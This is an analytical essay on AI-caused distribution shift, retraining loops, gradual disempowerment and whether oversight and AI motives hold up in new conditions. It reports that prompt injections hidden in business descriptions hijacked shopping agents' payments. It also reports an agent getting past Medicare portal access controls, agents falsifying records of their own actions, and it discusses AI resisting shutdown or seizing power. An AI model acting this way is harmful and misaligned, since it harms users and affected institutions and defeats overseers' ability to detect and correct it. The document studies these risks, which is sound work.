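U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. For items that usually cost $20, paying $20 for the right order scored 20, and paying $20 for the wrong one scored −20.

When the market showed the agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the maximum total score. With an ordinary search tool they did worse, but the leading companies' models still beat an imaginary shopper who always bought the cheapest meal without knowing about the extras. Agents that can ask questions seem able to find information missing from a menu.

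Showing the agents more businesses made their choices worse. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and they failed to find the good options among the additional ones. This is different from the problem with wider option sets described earlier.

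The agents also strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever taking the third. Bansal and colleagues point out that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their food or prices.

Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents by putting fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as system instructions in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

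The experiment used 2025 models with simple instructions, and newer models may compare offers more thoroughly. The market was also static, since neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier rounds. The experiment therefore shows a bias that could reshape a market, but does not show a market changing in response. To observe that, researchers would have to let the businesses adapt to the agents, then test the agents again in the resulting market.

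### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society as AI reshapes the economy, even if no AI system seizes power and there is no single dramatic advance in AI. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people.

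A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money when workers strike or emigrate, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If a dozen AI companies later pay most of the taxes, the government has more reason to please those companies. This can happen without anyone wanting it. Revenue works like a proxy for serving people, but only while people produce the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future.

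*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. It suggests that much of the response would have to come after deployment, by managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs. Income support would address the poverty but wouldn't restore people's bargaining power, because they would be relying on institutions that no longer needed them.

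*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a good criticism, because people who lose their jobs buy less and may become angry enough to organise, which might well interrupt that progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. People can evidently still obstruct AI development, but to prevent disempowerment they would have to do so before they lost too much power.

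Another objection is that the tasks left to people may become bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people permanently keep even 3% of tasks, labour's share of income eventually rises towards 100%, because human work is the scarce input. That share falls to zero only if machines take over every task. If the model is right, institutions would still need people unless automation were close to complete, though perhaps not as many as they need now.

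People also have sources of influence other than work. Pensioners vote, own property and receive public services. But they live among workers who expect to retire, which gives those workers a reason to treat them well. It is unclear whether these protections would last in a country where hardly anyone worked. Nine in ten executives report no effect on employment so far, so the case for gradual disempowerment still rests on a forecast of much fuller automation.

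### When many systems cause the shift together

Suppose 1,000 lenders each use an AI model, and their decisions together raise the national default rate by five percentage points. Each lender contributes 0.005 points. If one lender switched off its model to test its effect, it would find no measurable change in the national rate. To that lender, the rise looks external, like a recession, although the lenders together caused it.

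A developer whose system changes its own surroundings can, in principle, compare the world with and without that system. In the lenders' case, every such comparison would be reassuring, and someone would have to test the whole market to find the problem. Bansal and colleagues recommend simulating complete markets because parts that work well separately can cause trouble together. Such tests are harder to set up because competitors would have to share their models or let an outsider combine them.

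The problem is also harder to correct than harm from a single system, which a developer can remove by retraining that system. If the models of 1,000 lenders contribute equally to the problem, a lender that retrains its own model removes only a thousandth of the cause, pays the full cost of retraining, and may lose customers to the other 999.

Having many systems can also be a protection, because their mistakes may cancel out. If each system's error has variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average error of N systems has variance

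v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If each system's error has variance v, the variance of the average error across 1,000 systems is a thousandth of v when the errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 30% of v, and adding more systems barely reduces it. Many firms build their agents on models from the same few companies, so some correlation is likely. In the Magentic experiments, even models from different companies shared the preference for the first offer, so a mixture of them would have rewarded fast replies as a single model would.

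## Retraining a system on the world it has changed

When a system has altered its surroundings, its developers can collect data from the altered world and train it again. The retraining loop is the cycle of deploying a system, observing it, judging its behaviour, retraining it and redeploying it. Researchers have proved that such loops succeed under certain conditions, mostly for much simpler systems than those in the alignment argument. A capable system could violate several of these conditions.

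### Errors that lead to more errors

Imitation learning trains a model to copy a teacher. For example, a developer might record a person driving and train a model to predict the person's steering from the view of the road. The training data then contains only views that the person reached. Once the model drives, its own steering determines what it sees next. If it drifts towards the verge, it sees a view that a good driver rarely sees, and it has no examples of how to steer back.

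Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how much damage this can do. Suppose the model departs from the teacher's choice with probability p in the situations that the teacher visits, and each of the task's T steps costs between 0 and 1. The model's total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as

pT²

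The square appears because the model has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the bound is 10. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the bound would grow only in proportion to T and would be 0.1 here.

Harm can grow this way when a mistake spoils its own step and all later ones. A model with a 0.1% chance of error at each step would then spoil about 4.9 steps out of 100 on average, and about 18.8 out of 200. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the harm, though a test on situations the teacher encountered would show 99.9% accuracy in both cases.

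More data from the teacher may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a model to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Training it on more laps by a human player did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

### Having the teacher label the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

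1. The teacher performs the task, and the developer trains a first model on the record.
2. The model performs the task, and the teacher labels each situation it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there.
3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole collection.
4. The developer repeats the last two steps and keeps the model that does best in a separate check.

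With about one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. The method also helped in a version of Super Mario Bros., where the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so a model trained only on the teacher's play often got stuck against one. DAgger collected examples of being stuck, and later models learned to get free.

The guarantee for DAgger limits the extra cost to roughly

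upT

plus a constant. Here p is the error of the best single model on the situations collected over all the rounds. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, which brings back the square.

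The guarantee also requires enough rounds, a kind of model that can fit the teacher's answers in all the collected situations, and a suitable learning algorithm. Most importantly, someone must be able to identify the right action in any situation the learner reaches.

The two games made these conditions easy to meet. Super Tux Kart put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall. The teacher for Mario was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of any action. DAgger also needs the early models to make mistakes so that later ones can learn from them, which is fine when the worst result is a fall in a game.

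### When the model changes its data

In the racing game, the learner's errors move the kart, but the track stays the same. In performative prediction, the deployed model changes the data, as when a lender's high interest rates cause defaults. The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo and colleagues, examines whether repeated retraining eventually stops changing the model in such cases. Each round picks the parameters with the smallest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

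The answer depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how far the data move when the model changes. Formally, W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖, where D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying parameters θ. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness, β**, limits how abruptly the loss changes. Its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters.
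- **Strong convexity, γ**, means that the loss is bowl-shaped in the parameters and curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. A steeply curved bowl has a well-defined lowest point, so a small change in the data moves the best parameters only a little.

Suppose a company predicts a department's monthly spending, in thousands of dollars, and sets the department's budget at that figure. Average spending is 10 plus s times the budget, because the department spends more when its budget is larger. The company starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains each month on the latest spending. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so retraining converges if s is below 1.

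| Retraining round | Prediction, s = 0.5 | Prediction, s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Eventually | 20 | No limit |

With s = 0.5, each round halves the distance to 20, but with s = 1.2, each correction raises spending by more than the error it removes. The first round gives the same prediction in both cases, so the company could not tell from one successful retraining which case it was in.

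As with the 1,000 lenders, testing one model alone can hide the problem. Suppose twelve firms predict the same quantity, and a one-unit change in any firm's prediction moves that quantity by 0.1. A firm that varied only its own prediction would measure a sensitivity of 0.1 and expect to converge almost at once. But if all twelve firms retrain together, their combined sensitivity is 1.2, so their predictions diverge.

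Retraining can also cycle without settling. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts it will be busy, and fill it whenever the app predicts it will be quiet. Each prediction makes the opposite one correct, so the retrained app alternates between them forever. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example to show that a stable model may not exist if the data can change abruptly.

Retraining can converge in some real cases that don't meet the condition. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants using 18,357 credit records. Applicants could change three of their ten characteristics, such as their number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but did not converge when they responded strongly. A procedure that took one small gradient step per round also converged for weak responses, even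 though none of the simulated settings met the theorem's condition for that procedure.

The theorem does not apply to large neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Retraining also has a more basic limit, which is that it can make predictions accurate without testing whether their effects are worthwhile. In the budget example, the company's predictions are accurate once they reach 20, but the department then spends twice what it would have spent with no budget effect, whether or not the extra spending is worthwhile.

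### Changes that outlast the model that caused them

*Performative Prediction* assumes that the data depend only on the model currently deployed, so redeploying a model later gives the same data. This leaves out habits and anything else that builds up over time. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) points out that a loan applicant may need months to build up a credit history in response to a new model. Data from the first few weeks would then understate the model's effect.

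In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model. They show that retraining still converges if both influences are weak enough, but the requirement is stricter than when only the model matters. In one of their examples, retraining would converge for any sensitivity to the model below 1 if the old data had no influence. When the old data and the model have equal influence, it converges only for sensitivities below 1/2.

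The budget example behaves in the same way. Let m be the share of last month's spending that carries over as habit, so that average spending is

10 + s × budget + m × last month's spending

With the department's response to its budget held at s = 0.5, the predictions depend on the carry-over, m. With no carry-over, they converge to 20. With m = 0.3, they run 10, 18, 24.4 and converge to 50. With m = 0.5, they run 10, 20, 30 and rise without limit.

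A company could also leave a model in place until the data stop changing, then retrain it. Brown and colleagues studied this approach for a population whose groups learn about a new model at different speeds. Waiting needed fewer rounds of retraining but took about as long overall to reach a stable result. Waiting would not help the company in the last case, because spending under a fixed budget always settles above that budget.

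Most real systems meet external shift as well. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine it with self-generated shift by writing the data at time t as

(1 − α)D(θ) + αP_t

where P_t changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, and α is its share. A larger external share weakens the feedback. Suppose half the company's records come from a second department whose spending averages 10 whatever the forecast. Even with s = 1.2, the predictions now run 10, 16, 19.6 and settle at 25. But if the external part keeps moving, the stable model moves with it. Lee and Zrnic prove a limit on the extra loss from retraining that grows with the total distance the stable model travels. Retraining therefore works well when the world changes slowly, but can do badly when it changes fast and unpredictably.

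Researchers have extended these results to models that generate some of their own training data. According to the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, retraining a generative model partly on its own output converges if that output is a small enough share of the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects such stability results with model collapse.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the search for one stable model, noting that such a model may not exist, or may be intractable to compute, when predictions strongly affect the data. It instead derives stability from low regret, which means that over many rounds a learner does nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. The result is much more general than the original theorem because it allows predictions to affect the data in any way. But it still concerns how well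 models fit the data they cause, so a population could become poorer or more dependent on a system while the system's predictions remained stable.

### When training rewards a system for causing shift

A model can reduce its errors by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* contains a simple example, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 62.5%, which exactly matches the resulting chance of heads. A forecast of 66.7% overstates the resulting chance of 63.3%, but its average squared error is slightly smaller because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

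Ordinary retraining does not produce the exaggerated forecast, because each round treats the latest data as given. A process that compares the results of whole deployments might well produce it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced" for what Byrnes calls "self-generated" shift. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

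In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the intended prediction was zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round. If that removes a variance of 1 from the next round, it reduces the squared error there by about four times as much.

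In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained the agent half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. Because the researchers set up training so that only the present round counted, the agent should have defected every time. Cooperating counted as a failure because it meant the agent was giving up points now to improve its own future conditions.

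Standard training without an outer loop mostly passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, although neither the task nor the measure of success had changed. The copying step could select learners that had ended up in better conditions, which each learner's own training could not do. A different algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three out of five runs without a copying step. It attributed the benefits of its previous action to its present one, because the two were usually the same.

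Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners among copies of the environment. When a learner improves its surroundings, the next learner placed there gets the benefit, so the copying step no longer favours the one that made the improvement. In both tests, swapping reduced the failures almost to the level of ordinary training, although learners in small populations with frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

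The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender. Recommending a topic made users more interested in it, and users who disliked their recommendations used the service less. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, learners from population-based training caused more shift only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the incentive.

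Krueger and colleagues built the shift into their simulation, so the experiment can't show how much real recommenders change people. It does show that the way developers select models can reward a shift even when no single model's training does. A company that releases several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most satisfied users after three months is doing something similar to population-based training, and might select a version that has made its users easier to please. Swapping user groups between versions would be sensible, but the recommender result is a reason not to rely on it.

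Developers want some of the shifts that a system causes. A system that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer, so the situations it learned to detect also become rarer. A rule against causing any shift would therefore also prevent useful work. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes how choosing models for their long-term effect on the data resembles reinforcement learning, where agents routinely act to reach better situations. Developers still have to decide which changes they want, and they can't determine that from a prediction loss alone.

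### Whether the correction comes in time

Even a retraining loop that converges may be too slow. Suppose the world drifts away from what a system has learned at 1 unit a month, and developers retrain the system every two months. If each retraining closes the gap completely, the gap reaches 2 units before the next one. If the drift doubles, the gap reaches 4. A system that works safely up to a gap of 3 will then fail before every retraining, even though the developers have kept to a schedule that used to work. To prevent this, they would have to retrain it at least every month and a half.

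This assumes that developers can use today's data today. If collecting the data, judging them and training the system takes L months, and developers retrain every I months while the world drifts at v units a month, the largest gap is

v(I + L)

With a delay of one month, the original schedule already leaves a gap of 3, the most the system can tolerate. Retraining more often shortens the interval I but not the delay L. If the drift starts at 1 unit per month and doubles every year, then after about 19 months the world changes by more than 3 units during the delay alone, and even continuous retraining is too slow.

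Feedback from the system can also widen the gap. In the budget example with s = 0.5 and no carry-over, suppose the department's basic needs rise by 1 unit a month for outside reasons. The company starts from a stable prediction and retrains every two months. The gap is 2 just before the first retraining, 3 before the second and 3.5 before the third, and it approaches 4. Each correction raises the budget, which raises spending, so part of each later gap comes from the company's previous correction. In general, the gap approaches 1/(1 − s) times what outside drift alone would cause, or ten times as much when s = 0.9.

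*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean the room a learning process has before something corrects it. Ev's 100,000-year absence left an enormous amount of slack. According to a commenter on the post, people on Pope's side would worry if AI training left a lot of slack, but they think it leaves little. People on Yudkowsky's side doubt that training would be safe even with little slack, because they are unsure that people could or would use the chance to correct a system. The timing formula addresses only the part of this disagreement that concerns speed.

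Observation can be the slowest part of the loop, as a 2026 incident in Australia illustrates. An OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending when it met access controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around them (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). It then read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The government and OpenAI said there was no evidence that it had reached patient records.

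EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the access to 18 June. OpenAI said it learned of the breach in August, during a broader review of its agents' activity prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Jose and Thomas note that the government's own systems had not detected the breach either.

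OpenAI therefore took at least six weeks to notice what its agent had done. A company that updated its model every month would have completed a full round of retraining without this event in its data. The portal and its controls existed before the agent arrived, so the incident is evidence of slow observation rather than of self-generated shift. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing past activity, which it could presumably have done sooner, so the incident isn't evidence that observation has to be slow.

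### Where the theorems stop applying

Most of these results assume that the world can recover from what a system does, and irreversible acts break that assumption. DAgger's guarantee is strong only when the teacher can easily repair a mistake. Brown and colleagues assume that if a model stays in place, the data eventually settle at a level that depends only on the model and not on what came before it. But if a system publishes the recipe for a dangerous chemical, people will still have that recipe even if retraining stops the system from publishing another.

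Large numbers of actions make this worse. If one decision in a million caused irreversible harm, agents making a billion decisions a month, as Anthropic's did in August, would cause about a thousand such harms before monthly retraining could correct their behavior. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but it illustrates why retraining, which corrects errors after they occur, must be paired with a safeguard that blocks certain actions beforehand.

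Missing labels are a more ordinary problem. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so retraining on its own loans cannot correct a mistaken refusal. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accepting some losses. Even then, it may take five years to learn whether a borrower repays a five-year loan in full. Results for a new drug or financial product can be just as slow to arrive, and people may not know which outcomes to measure. DAgger avoids these problems by assuming a teacher who can immediately give the right answer in any situation the learner reaches. People probably could not do that for a system whose inventions they barely understand.

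Labels can also mislead when decisions have shaped them. Krueger and colleagues cite a case in which asthmatic patients with pneumonia appeared to be at lower risk than others because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A model trained on those records could lead doctors to treat asthmatic patients less aggressively, and retraining would reveal the error only after some patients had suffered from it.

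Retraining might never reveal an error if the system influences the people who judge it. Suppose an assistant gradually makes its users easier to please. Their ratings go up, and retraining on those ratings strengthens the behaviour that changed the users. A system that can alter the records of its own actions creates a similar problem, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified such records.

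Developers could try to measure a system's influence by deploying slightly different versions and comparing the results. Lee and Zrnic analyse methods of this kind, which can find the model that does best after taking its own effects into account. For a model with d parameters, their guarantee limits the total extra loss over T rounds to roughly d√T, even when the best model does not change. The average per round is therefore about d/√T, which falls below 1 only after about d² rounds. A model with ten parameters would need about 100 rounds, but one with a billion would need a billion billion. This guarantee is therefore useless for a language model, though better methods may need far fewer rounds.

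A comparison group is often more practical. A developer could withhold a system from some regions or users, then compare them with the rest. This would have exposed the rise in the department's spending, because a similar department with no forecast-based budget would have kept spending 10. The comparison works only while the group remains unaffected, and a new drug or software can reach people who never use the system that invented it.

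## Whether oversight and good motives can hold in unfamiliar conditions

Retraining works only if people can tell what the system should have done, and the system's own inventions can make that difficult. But developers may not need to foresee every invention. People could judge each one when it appears, or the system could have motives that lead it to act well in situations nobody predicted.

In a hypothetical case, three regions share a river, and their governments tell an AI system to settle water disputes "while keeping decisions accountable to the public". The system proposes an assembly of software delegates, one for each of six million residents. Each delegate interviews its resident and then bargains with the others, and together they sign thousands of binding water agreements a day. Residents can overrule their own delegates, but doing so reopens every agreement that depended on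 the original decision. No parliament, court or market has ever worked this way. The officials who wrote the instruction had in mind elected ministers who explain themselves to voters, and they must now decide whether the assembly follows it.

### Judging what one could not have produced

Millidge (2024) argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that judging an outcome is probably easier than bringing it about. He concludes that an AI's sense of which outcomes are good should generalize further than its ability to produce them, the reverse of what Soares and Yudkowsky expect. Part of his evidence is that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models whose outputs they score.

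Byrnes sums up this side of the debate by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against anyone making one. On this view, if people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. When the AI is unsure, it can ask people or choose a cautious option.

Checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applies this idea to mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. An evaluator trained on human judgements at levels 1 to 3 could usefully score solutions at levels 4 and 5. This is evidence that judgement can extend beyond the examples people supply, but mathematics is a favourable case because its problems have definite answers.

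The river officials would recognise some failures at once, such as dry taps or flooded farms. They would find it much harder to tell whether residents still governed themselves. That might take years to become clear, and by then farmers would have planted crops and taken out loans based on the agreements.

Officials who are better at judging proposals than at producing them also won't necessarily judge well enough. Suppose they approve 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, 90% of the approved ones will be good. If only one in 20 is good, only 32% of the approved ones will be, even though the officials judge as well as before. That share will fall further if the system searches for proposals that officials tend to approve, because it will also find bad ones that they mistake for good. Millidge's comparison doesn't specify how accurate the judges are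 or how many proposals are good.

### Understanding people and caring what they want

Models learn a great deal about human concepts early in training, and a commenter on Byrnes's post argues that this gives developers a large advantage over Ev, who gave people only crude drives. Models have read court judgments, thousands of philosophy books and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions to them. Another commenter adds that goals based on concepts should carry over to new situations better than goals based on sensations. For example, a sweetness detector responds to sugar in any food, whereas someone who wants to be healthy can ask whether a new food is good for them.

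The river system would know centuries of argument about what makes a government accountable, and could probably predict many of the residents' objections, but it might not care about any of this. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* says the main obstacle is not that an AI would misunderstand its supervisors. Training favours simple patterns, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations but gives less help to behaviour in line with human values. For example, "do what the officials would want if they understood" and "do what the officials will approve" recommend the same actions whenever the officials understand the proposal. Training on such cases can't show which one a system has learned.

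The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand something without caring about it, but in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* he argues that if a model understands human concepts early, they are more likely to shape its motives. He also complains that people who worry about alignment often treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence and ignore good behaviour. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that success at current levels of ability is some evidence, but the predicted failure comes at higher levels.

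### Whether a motive survives repeated change

Byrnes accepts that an AI with a robust motive to obey could apply it in many different situations. But he asks whether obedience would last in a system that keeps making discoveries, each of which may change its concepts and options. Experiments would correct a bad theory, but they would not correct a bad new understanding of "obedience".

Even a small risk adds up over many changes. If each major change has a 1% chance of spoiling the motive, the motive has a 37% chance of surviving 100 changes and a 5% chance of surviving 300. If reviewers catch and repair nine failures in ten, those chances rise to about 90% and 74%.

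This calculation treats every change as a separate chance of failure. The outlook is better if some systems have sturdy motives and others have fragile ones. Suppose that half of all systems have motives that never fail, and the other half have motives that fail at 10% of changes. A system that has come through 20 changes without failing then has an 89% chance of having sturdy motives. Good behaviour so far can be reassuring for roughly this reason, but only if later changes strain the motive in the same way as earlier ones did.

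Human history gives a reason to doubt that good motives will hold in unfamiliar conditions. A motive can seem stable simply because nobody has yet invented something that would divert it. Byrnes observes that culture often drifts over time towards things that satisfy innate drives more directly, such as video games, social media and fentanyl. Individuals can resist this drift. Byrnes, for example, has no wish to try cocaine. People's strongest values come from social drives and still centre on other people, because technology has so far offered only weak substitutes. He worries that convincing AI companions could change that.

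The experiments on AI agents described earlier give mixed results. A coding agent became much less likely to refuse malware requests when it had notes on its own ordinary work, and a written instruction to be careful restored only part of its caution. But most of the models that Lynch and colleagues put in a fictional AI company never acted covertly against its staff, even though the researchers chose the setting because it might produce failures. Neither experiment followed a system through a long series of its own discoveries, which is the condition Byrnes asks about.

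### Keeping people in the loop

One reply to Byrnes is that people will take part in every round of discovery. Whenever people and the AI find a new option together, the people can say what they think of it, so the AI never has to guess far beyond what they have told it. Most people used language models in roughly this way when he wrote in January 2025. The model offered ideas, and a person chose among them and built on the good ones.

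Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to project this arrangement into the future, because he expects people to build AI that can do the choosing and building itself. He also sees a chicken-and-egg problem in plans for AI to take over alignment research. He was willing to assume that AI tools would make researchers perhaps 50% more productive, but he thought a tenfold gain would require autonomous systems, the same systems the research is supposed to make safe.

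By 2026, Anthropic's research staff were reporting a gain between those two figures. Claude was leading a growing share of the company's AI research, with people supervising but doing less of the work themselves.

The river officials could help design the assembly and approve each rule, but reviewing its decisions would be much harder. If fifty people each reviewed one agreement an hour, they would get through 400 in an eight-hour day, and the delegates sign thousands.

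Reviewers could use AI systems to evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone, an approach called scalable oversight that Carlsmith describes in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. They might start with a trusted system slightly less capable than the one they're evaluating, run many copies of it, and divide the evaluation into smaller tasks. For the assembly, one group of copies could look for residents who lose out repeatedly, and another could check whether delegates reported their residents' views accurately.

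Carlsmith doubts that this works across a large gap in ability. He asks whether a giant team of average online workers could learn to evaluate research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, AI agents far outdid two human researchers at finding ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. This is somewhat encouraging, but the supervisor was also a model and the answers were known, so the experiment doesn't show how much AI help would improve officials' judgement of a new institution.

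### Motives that persist without people

A second reply is that good motives will last even when no human is overseeing the AI. On this view, an AI asked to design a protein that folds into a certain shape will use its inventiveness on the protein rather than on finding strange new ways to satisfy its own drives.

Byrnes asks what would ensure that an AI's good motives persist. People came to satisfy their urge to explore with video games, and an AI might find an equally surprising way to satisfy the desires it got from training. Soares argues that open-ended discovery requires a system to think about its own thinking, and that such a system will sooner or later reconsider its goals. Byrnes isn't sure he accepts this argument. He thinks good motives won't persist by default, but that making them persist isn't hopeless, and he would want to know how a particular system gained its ability to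 make discoveries.

He has a further worry that applies even if the motives persist. Governments allow and often fund research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks the risk of catastrophic leaks far outweighs the benefits. An AI that did whatever governments preferred would help them do this research. An AI that tried to talk them out of it would need good judgement from some source other than their preferences. Millidge's argument can't explain where that judgement would come from if the AI gets its sense of good outcomes from what people already want.

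In the river case, the ministers might welcome the assembly because it would spare them blame for water shortages. An obedient system would then set it up for them, and its obedience would not protect the residents.

### Specifying motives better than Ev did

A third reason for optimism is that developers have better tools than Ev, who had to rely on innate drives. Developers can study a model's internal workings and supervise it during and after training. They might even identify a concept the model has learned, such as human flourishing, and make that concept the model's explicit goal.

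Byrnes has proposed a plan of this kind, but he now claims little more than that such plans are not certain to cause human extinction. The chosen concept would have to keep working through every later change in the system's knowledge and options, without further correction. Human history can't show whether it would, because Ev never fixed a learned concept as anyone's permanent goal.

The river system illustrates the problem with fixing a concept. If its idea of accountability stays exactly as it was in training, the system may have no sensible answer about six million software delegates. If it can revise the idea, its answer will depend on the revision, so the developers have less control over that answer than they thought.

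A commenter is more hopeful because AI has been improving fairly gradually. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find what is missing from their instructions and add it before the next. Byrnes answers that he is concerned with systems that learn autonomously, and that we can't determine how those would turn out from the behaviour of systems that lack this ability. Systems that learn autonomously could go through many changes between generations.

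### Endorsing the process instead of the result

Byrnes also describes a fourth possibility, which he calls a cop-out. Developers could stop trying to predict where a system's discoveries will lead and decide that they approve of the process. In the same way, most people are content to let their children's generation inherit the world without knowing what it will choose. Developers could try to build AI with social and moral drives they admire, probably similar to human ones, and then count as good whatever it came to want after learning and reflection. Byrnes does not think current training produces such a system by default.

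Under this approach, the officials would ask whether the system had good values and had thought carefully, and would accept its proposal if so. They would no longer ask whether the assembly matched their idea of accountability.

The comparison with children is partly persuasive, since parents who insisted on approving every later moral change might have preserved slavery. But it depends on conditions that an AI may not meet. Children inherit human drives, grow up among adults who influence them for years, and take power gradually from people much like themselves. A developer who has checked only how an AI behaves in familiar situations knows far less about it than parents know about a child, and so has less reason to trust it with power.

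### Motives that reject kinds of action

In his essay on human-like motivations, published in November 2025 shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts that a superintelligent AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with all its power would probably create a world of almost no value to people. He therefore asks only for AI that follows instructions and does not go rogue, not for AI whose motives people could trust with the whole future. Going rogue, as he uses the term, includes resisting shutdown and seizing power. The AI's safety would depend mainly on motives that reject certain kinds of action.

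A motive to reject an action is different from a motive to prevent it. A system that wanted as few lies as possible might tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, while a system that rejects lying would refuse to tell the first, even if it could predict the other five.

Carlsmith expects motives of this sort to tolerate more error. He compares them to an image classifier, which can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from a person's. The difference would matter more if someone searched for the most cat-like image possible, because the search might find an image that only the classifier would label a cat. A rule against seizing power works more like recognition. The system discards plans that break the rule, then chooses among the rest on other grounds.

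He also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman version of honesty. It might disagree with people about bizarre hypothetical cases but still refuse every lie it has a real opportunity to tell. That would be enough for him, because he wants safe behaviour only on the dangerous inputs the system actually meets, meaning situations in which it could successfully go rogue.

The river system should first check whether the plan takes power that people could not take back. If officials could never dissolve the assembly, the system should reject the plan, whatever its benefits. If they could dissolve it, the system might still be wrong about what "accountable" means, but the likely result would be a bad water policy that officials could change.

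### Where such motives could fail

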